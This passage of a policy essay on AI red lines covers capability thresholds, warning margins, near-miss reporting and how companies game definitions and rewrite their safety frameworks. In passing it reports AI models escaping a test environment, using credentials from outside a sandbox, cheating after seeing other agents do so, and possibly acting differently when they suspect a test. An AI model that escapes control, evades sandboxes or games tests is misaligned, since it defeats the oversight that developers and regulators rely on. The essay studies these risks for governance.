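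A researcher at a leading company expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" later and to block harmless progress. Almost all participants preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has automated research. Reports would give governments better evidence, but someone would still have to decide which report should lead a company to stop. The sample was small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

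*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found more support for thresholds among 166 experts, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in autumn 2024. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders scored highest, at 1.56, while the statement that they should be numerical scored only 0.62. The experts also agreed that a company whose system crosses a red line should pause development (1.27). However, the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate, so its results may overstate support for them.

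### What a factor of two is worth

Fast growth makes the exact position of a line less important. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model family whose horizon is now H₀ will reach a limit H in

3.6 × log₂(H/H₀) months.

Doubling the limit therefore adds 3.6 months to the time models take to reach it, and raising it tenfold adds 12 months. The essay on OpenAI's red line suggests halting at a horizon of two months of human work, or about 330 working hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach that limit in about 13 months. They would reach a one-month limit in about nine and a half months and a four-month limit in about 16 and a half. Horizons would grow about 100-fold if negotiators spent two years arguing over which limit was right.

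The cost of a misplaced line depends on what happens when a model reaches it. Suppose developers must then pause until they have a particular safeguard. Halving the limit starts the pause 3.6 months earlier, so it lengthens the pause by at most 3.6 months. If pausing costs the world $50 billion a month, the mistake costs up to $180 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, a line that lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.36 percentage points is worth that extra cost. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the cost of the pause that a correctly placed line would also cause. A critic could reply that the line would lower the chance very little if some developers ignored it. That is a serious objection, but it applies equally to a line in exactly the right place.

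The calculation helps much less with a permanent ban, because halving the limit would mean forever giving up whatever systems between the two limits could have done. The argument is therefore strongest for a pause with a stated end, but most supporters of red lines want prohibitions that hold without exception.

### Training compute as a proxy

Existing laws mostly use training compute as a proxy for ability. The table compares the figures in European law and American state law with those in a draft international agreement from MIRI.

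| Rule | Training operations | What happens above the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Training needs monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Training is illegal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must report critical safety incidents, among other duties |
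| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The developer has similar duties |

MIRI's ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold at which California asks for reports. The thresholds differ because MIRI wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, while California's legislators wanted to regulate a few large developers. No formula connects any of these numbers to a level of danger.

A compute threshold is easy to apply before training starts, but it becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models included some that were the most capable in the world when they were released. California's threshold also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement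 learning, which may bring some of them over it, but a rule meant for the strongest models could still miss many of them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed larger training runs would keep making models more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before answering.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They were more favourable to using compute to choose which systems need a closer look (0.68), although private-sector respondents leaned slightly against this.

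### The perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers.

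A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token of a test text with N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions. Researchers take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They also call the result pretraining loss.

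Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, which would be close to a Schelling point, and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. At the pace that Cotra and Denain found before February 2026, a fall of 0.022 a year, OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross that range. At the later pace of 0.156 a year, they would take about seven weeks, so it hardly matters which end of the range the limit is set at.

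Perplexity has advantages over the other proxies. It reflects gains in efficiency, which compute does not, and one commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers it to compute for this reason. Measuring it also requires no scaffold or clever prompting, which leaves little room to dispute how hard the evaluators tried.

But the figures from different companies are not directly comparable. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters and the terms −ln pᵢ add up to 175 for each. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50, and only the second appears to be far past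 the limit. Dividing by characters gives 0.175 for both. The models would also have to be tested on the same text. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, so an independent body would need to keep a secret text and run every company's model on it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. His main example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more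 capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, which is a common problem with proxies. Limiting only pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models behaviour nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

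The o3 example rules out perplexity as the only trigger, but it doesn't refute Pachocki's proposal, which combines perplexity with "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Of these, the effect on AI research is closest to what people fear from self-improvement, and it is also the hardest to measure. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Before a treaty could set a limit on this measure, an outsider would have to compare similar teams working with and without the model, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to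 take its best tool away from half its researchers.

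## Warning thresholds, safety margins and near misses

A limit on a model's abilities does little good if a developer can cross it between tests. If evaluators find in April that a model crossed a red line in February, they can only report the failure. States that want a red line never to be crossed therefore need a warning line below it, where developers and governments must start acting in time to prevent a breach. Where to put the red line is partly a matter of convention, but drafters can calculate how far below it the warning line should be.

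### How large the margin must be

In the worst case, a developer's best model passes the warning line the day after a test, so nobody notices until the next one. The developer and governments then need time to confirm the result, agree on a response and carry it out, and newer models may keep improving throughout. The test may also have understated the model's ability. Suppose ability doubles every d months, tests are t months apart, deciding and acting takes a months, and a test can understate ability by a factor of k. The red line then has to be at least

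M = 2^((t + a)/d) × k

times as high as the warning line.

If tests are three months apart and acting on a result takes six months, ability doubles 2.5 times before the response takes effect, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The warning line then needs a margin of about 5.7-fold (2^2.5), before allowing for measurement error. For a red line at a time horizon of 330 working hours, as suggested in the essay on OpenAI's red line, the warning line would be at 58 hours. Public models, now at up to 27 hours, would reach it in about four months. But ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that raises the margin to 13-fold and lowers the warning line to 25 hours, which public models have already passed.

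In this example, acting faster would reduce the margin more than testing more often. Monthly tests would reduce it from 5.7-fold to 3.8-fold, while cutting the response time from six months to one would reduce it to 2.2-fold. Governments can save time by agreeing on the response in advance. The Future Society describes a proposal for capability triggers that would automatically tighten restrictions before wider risks of losing control arise, though nobody has yet defined the triggers. Drafters should also allow for faster progress. If the doubling time fell by a third, to 2.4 months, the margin would have to exceed 13-fold even with perfect tests.

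The formula only works for a quantity that grows fairly steadily, as time horizons have. Success rates can jump, as they did on the Zero Energy range, where no percentage threshold would have given a warning. To get a warning in such cases, evaluators would need an easier test, such as one of the UK institute's earlier ranges.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already calls for developers to set a safety margin. The margin must take account of improvements after the assessment, tests that understate ability, and safeguards that somebody bypasses or switches off. The code says the margin must be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a size. Developers must normally update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and at the current pace time horizons roughly triple over that period.

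Some military risks develop too quickly for a safety margin measured in months. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports a warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One of the experts, Jiang of Fudan University, proposed a hotline for AI incidents, which would at least let one government tell the other that its own system had malfunctioned.

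### Warnings in nuclear safety and aviation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's standard goals are to detect diversion of this amount within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

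An AI treaty could set its testing intervals in the same way. If developers can get from the warning line to the red line in nine months, a yearly test is too infrequent. Nuclear goals can stay much the same for decades because the chemistry doesn't change, but METR's doubling time has roughly halved. The IAEA's quantities are also disputed, and in the 1990s the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that skilled designers could make a bomb with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI thresholds that assume an attacker of average skill have the same weakness.

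Governments rate nuclear accidents and incidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events at level 7. An event can reach level 3 without releasing any radiation if it leaves few or no safety barriers in place. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain was rated level 3 because it disabled several safety systems. The scale's weakness is that countries rate their own events. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7.

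Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it has no power to punish airlines or pilots. NASA removes the names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to penalise anyone. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

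NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). Wei and Heim add that only 23 of about 800 companies joined NASA's version for American railways. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, because those developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data.

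### What developers must report now

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that causes harm, directly or indirectly, and an AI hazard as a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, as summarised in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026). This distinction fits red lines badly. If a model copied itself onto a stranger's server and did no damage, it would have crossed the red line on self-replication, but the OECD would probably count the event as a hazard.

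California's law has a similar gap. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. These three are loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, theft of or tampering with weights that has the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is deception of the developer, which can apply when nobody gets hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

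Under the EU code, developers must send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if nobody gets hurt), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that a model had left its test environment and reached an outside company. If nobody was injured, SB 53 would require a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the five-day deadline would apply if the escape was a serious breach. Neither text sets a deadline for reporting an escape that a firewall stopped. Under the code, a near miss may be a reason to update a model's risk report, and reports on serious incidents should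 include any connected near misses. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries might include an attempted escape, but the law doesn't explicitly require it.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose that some events be reported even if no one has been harmed. They base this on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, for which a country must report even a single case. The AI list would cover stolen model weights, loss of developer control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They tested their criteria on ten incidents and variants of them. The criteria classed five as needing an international response and two as needing an alert, and discarded the other three. One of those three was an alleged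 plot to make the poison ricin. They label this plot a near miss, so even a system with a category for near misses can overlook one.

### Breach, attempt or report

An AI near miss can be a failed attempt, an attempt that a safeguard stopped, or a success that happened only in a test. The table applies these three categories to self-replication and adds two related cases.

| Event | Why it didn't cross the line | Treatment |
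|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to install itself on a stranger's server but guesses the wrong password | Luck | Attempt |
| An agent has the right password, but its operator's firewall blocks the transfer | A safeguard worked | Attempt |
| A model's weights reach an outside server, but nobody starts them | Luck | Attempt, with the shortest deadline |
| An agent copies itself across a closed network in an approved test | The operator and the network's owner gave permission | Report |
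| A model passes the warning threshold in a routine test | Nothing has happened outside the test | Report |

None of these events should count as a breach by itself if the treaty prohibits only the act of self-replication. Under a red line on capability, the fourth event could meet the trigger, because such a line applies when a system succeeds in a test.

Criminal law punishes attempts because the offender meant to commit the crime. A company seldom intends its model to escape, so if the model attempts it, the company should have to report the attempt and fix the cause by a deadline. Hiding the attempt or missing the deadline would violate that duty. But if someone deliberately orders a model to spread across strangers' servers, national courts could try that person for an attempted crime even if the model fails.

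Regulators could rank attempts as the nuclear scale suggests, by the number of safeguards that were left. An agent that got past two barriers and was stopped at the third deserves more attention than one stopped at the first. Counting the attempts that reach the last barrier can also help estimate the risk before any crossing occurs. If that barrier fails once in 20 times, 40 such attempts should produce about two crossings, so a regulator has reason to act before the first one.

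### A rate as a warning

Anthropic has published a rate that could serve as a warning measure. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so these were successes in a test rather than real escapes. Under a 10 percent warning threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the Mythos 5 result and test its other safeguards, but the model would not have been banned.

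The drop to 3.1 percent is encouraging but ambiguous, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and it might behave less carefully when it doesn't suspect a test. Tests of single agents can also mislead, since Vaid's agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate get away with it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* argues that monitoring how close systems are to a red line must cover groups of agents as well as individual models.

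For harms that never stop entirely, Gomez and colleagues recommend looking for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. Test results suit this approach better than counts of reported near misses. If a company reports 20 near misses one year and 60 the next, it may have become more dangerous, reported more honestly, or run more agents. Evaluators can rule out at least the last two explanations by running the same scenarios on each new model.

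### Will anyone report?

Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. But a near miss has no victim to complain, so the company involved may be the only one that knows about it. If the company's report could be used as evidence against it, its lawyers will advise staff to stay silent or keep fewer records. In one survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

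Strict reporting duties can work without such protection. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. However, customers sometimes discover a data breach themselves, which makes hiding it risky.

The usual way to encourage companies to report near misses is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish those that report promptly. Suppose a report costs a developer $10 million in repairs and delays plus a $50 million fine, and regulators discover 20 percent of the near misses that companies hide. A company that cares only about money will stay silent unless being caught would cost it more than $300 million in total ($60 million divided by 0.2). If a safe harbour removes the fine for reporting, that threshold falls to $50 million ($10 million divided by 0.2).

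Current AI rules offer less than this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is unsure whether that principle will hold in practice. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the state's attorney general can still see them and can sue for penalties.

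Anonymity won't help companies much either. The EU chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about five to 15 developers would have to follow it, so a description of a near miss could identify the company even without its name. Protecting individual engineers would be more useful, because there are thousands of them. They could report to a technical body with no power to punish, as pilots report to NASA, while a separate body ruled on breaches. A treaty would also need to protect governments, because rivals could turn a state's report of a near miss in one of its laboratories into an accusation.

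Under a safe harbour, a regulator might learn of 40 near misses at one company and be unable to fine it for any of them. A company could even report reckless conduct to gain protection. Limits like those in aviation would prevent the worst abuses by denying protection for an actual crossing, for deliberate conduct, or for failing to fix a known fault. It is harder to decide whether investigators may use a report to find other evidence. Companies will see little value in the promise of protection if investigators can do this, but a ban could let one early report put a whole set of logs out of reach. For near misses, a ban seems worth that risk, since nobody has yet been harmed and the regulator can still order repairs.

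### Sitting on the warning line

Developers may treat a warning line as a target. If extra duties begin at 58 hours, a company has a reason to release a model that scores 57. An accurate score limits the problem, because the margin already assumes a model right at the line. The danger is that companies wait just below the line and then cross it together when one of them releases something better, leaving regulators with several urgent cases in the same quarter.

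Drafters can give developers less reason to stay right at the line by adding duties gradually, for example monthly tests from 20 hours and stronger protection of the weights from 40. They could also base duties on forecasts. The EU code already requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. A treaty could require action whenever a developer expects to cross the red line within nine months, whatever its current score. Developers would have an incentive to forecast slow progress, but inspectors could compare each forecast with what happened and require a larger margin from companies that repeatedly underestimated their progress.

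Officials also learn to ignore a warning that is always on. With the warning line at 25 hours, the alarm would sound on the day the treaty took effect, and governments would be tempted to raise the line just to silence it. They could justifiably raise it to about 98 hours, using the same formula and allowance for error, if they tested every month and could act within a month.

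## How definitions are gamed, and what can be done about it

A developer that keeps a model just below a warning line has obeyed the rule. Gaming occurs when the measured number falls but the danger doesn't, which is also Kaplan's worry about perplexity. People game a limit by designing a product to fall just under it, splitting one activity into several, relabelling the activity or using an exemption, and those who control the limit can rewrite it.

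### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions. One was a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved). The other was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600.

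Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the much faster H100 limited to the same data rate. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test".

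The slower link made it harder to train large models, because training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed, which brought both chips under the rule. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies couldn't sell the same computing power as a larger number of small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of 2,368, just under a new limit of 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a finished model. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and three months later it agreed to grant licences.

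Much of the problem in 2022 came from joining the definition's conditions with "and". When a definition requires several conditions at once, a designer can avoid it by missing whichever one is easiest to miss. Joining the conditions with "or" prevents this, but the definition then covers more harmless products.

### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For a new ballistic missile, range meant the longest distance it had flown in a test. For a cruise missile, it meant the distance the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, which outsiders could judge mainly by watching flight tests. The treaty also allowed a country to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher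 on land, provided it used the launcher only for tests.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. By his account, each test looked lawful separately, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

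Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military officers. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission for disputes could act only if both sides agreed. The United States published no flight data, partly to protect its intelligence sources, so other governments had to decide whom to believe. NATO backed the United States, which left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025 Reuters cited a Ukrainian military source as saying that a 9M729 fired at Ukraine had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

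The INF Treaty defined range well, and a better definition would hardly have helped. Russia's alleged evasion relied on an exemption, on splitting the tests, and on no one having the right to examine the missile.

### Splitting, relabelling and exemptions elsewhere

American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, withdrew $952,000 in smaller amounts after bank staff asked about his larger withdrawals. He pleaded guilty in 2015 to evading the reports. US law makes it a crime to split transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally.

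Stephen McFadden sold synthetic stimulants as "bath salts" in packets marked "not for human consumption". The label was meant to avoid a US law on drugs that resemble prohibited ones, which applies only to substances intended for people to consume. A jury convicted him anyway, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2015 because the trial judge had told the jury too little about what McFadden had to know to be guilty.

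Japan kept hunting whales after an international ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, using an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme since 2005 and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The judges asked whether the programme's design and the number of whales killed were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to decide whether the scientists were sincere. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly compares quantities with purposes. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

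### How the same methods would work with AI

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes definitions based on training compute particularly easy to game. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a school mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning.

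If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, few enough to be exempt from all oversight under MIRI's draft. Including the original training of the Qwen model, on 18 trillion tokens, raises the total to about 3.5 × 10^24. Adding the initial training of the DeepSeek model that wrote the examples raises it to about 6.8 × 10^24. Both totals are above the level at which MIRI's draft would make training illegal. Whether the training is exempt or illegal therefore depends on whether the count includes the training of these earlier models.

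OpenAI's April 2025 framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model distilled from one below the "High" threshold, unless there is reason to believe that the distilled model's abilities have increased significantly. This is reasonable for a smaller copy of a safe model, but it relies on the developer to notice an increase.

Developers can also stay under a compute limit by splitting the work. Unless regulators added their work together, four affiliated companies could each retrain the same model with 30 percent of its original computing power, staying below the European guidelines' limit of a third while together more than doubling the total. Improvements made after training, such as a better scaffold, may not count. One remedy is to retest on a schedule. Since 2024 Anthropic's policy had called for new tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six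 months of accumulated improvements after training.

A rule that requires human approval can be gamed in a different way, by having people approve requests they haven't really considered. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. An AI agent that makes 3,000 requests in an eight-hour day would leave a single approver less than ten seconds for each, but the log would still show 3,000 human approvals.

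According to The Future Society, participants in the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to combine this with a national security claim. They expected both to defend superficial human oversight as sufficient by arguing that winning the AI race against rivals such as China is in everyone's interest. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention lets its parties leave out national security activities. The word "exclusively" usefully limits the Act's exemption, because a model that a company also sells to the public is still covered. A red line that exempted all military systems would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

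### Companies that rewrite their own limits

AI companies can change the limits in their own safety frameworks, whereas Nvidia had to work around a limit that the government had set. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category for model autonomy that included self-replication. In April 2025 OpenAI split this category. Self-improvement kept thresholds that require safeguards, but "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a Research Category, which has no such thresholds. To have thresholds, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that its account of how replication could cause harm was not yet mature enough, and that the category might qualify later.

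The new definition of replication is also narrow. It requires crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must also do this without using an ability from another tracked category. A model that hacked its way from server to server, as in Palisade's experiment, would therefore fall under the cybersecurity thresholds. This division makes sense if those thresholds catch it, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high.

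OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it needs a response from society as a whole and doesn't meet the definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old Critical threshold covered a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their interests, and that society could not handle such a model even with advance warning.

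According to Fortune (2025), another change was that OpenAI, which had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high" risk ones with precautions. This change was smaller than it sounded, because the old rating for release already took safeguards into account and a dangerous model could qualify then too. The clause on competitors matters more. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

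The framework's first serious test came in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires a halt until safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and said the framework would change. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model was Critical and set out the safeguards for its release.

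OpenAI did add new monitoring, which increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped because the company underestimated it. But OpenAI decided what counted as adequate, so it also controlled how long any halt had to last.

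Anthropic changed its policy more openly and more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them, but neither condition is likely to hold in a close race.

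Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available. American politics had turned towards competitiveness. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

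Campaigners object that a company can reinterpret its limit whenever the next model would cross it. Anthropic's changelog partly supports this objection. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more evaluation and preparation. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those protections had to stop. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the fourth since February, and the second of those four to revise the threshold for automated research. Under that version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

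Anthropic explained each of these changes, and some of the explanations are good. It argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak. Revisions can also add limits, as when Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level to its framework in April 2026. But companies give reasons for both honest corrections and convenient ones, and outsiders seldom have the evidence to tell them apart. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their published frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

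One partial remedy, a suggestion reported by The Future Society, is for developers to record their models' abilities and limits in a tamper-proof form before release.

### Remedies and their price

Tax treaties have a general clause against gaming, called the principal purpose test. A tax authority may refuse a treaty benefit if it can reasonably conclude that getting the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by showing that granting it fits the object and purpose of the treaty. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, the evidence of a company's purpose would be its emails and design documents, so that purpose would be far easier to establish than a model's intention to deceive.

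The taxpayer's defence would make the clause hard to apply to the A800. Nvidia plainly designed the chip to avoid the licence, but it could argue that the rule was meant to leave slower chips on sale, and the A800 was slower. The clause works only if the drafters have stated the limit's purpose. Courts may also hold a government to the text it agreed to. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada let a Luxembourg company keep a treaty's tax exemption on a gain of more than $380 million, because Canada had knowingly left the treaty open to such companies.

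Drug law constantly faces the Novichok problem, because chemists alter prohibited molecules to get around bans. Under a 1986 US law, a substance counts as prohibited if its structure and effects are both "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug and it is meant for people to consume. This test can leave it unclear which substances are prohibited. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one stimulant, because expert chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. An AI treaty should compare measured abilities instead of structure, since two models with very different designs can be equally good at breaking into a network.

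Technical annexes are quicker to change than treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party, usually after six months. States give up some control in exchange for this speed, and the same procedure could be used to loosen a limit when industry complains. An AI treaty could require a larger majority for loosening limits, though this would keep some limits that prove needlessly strict.

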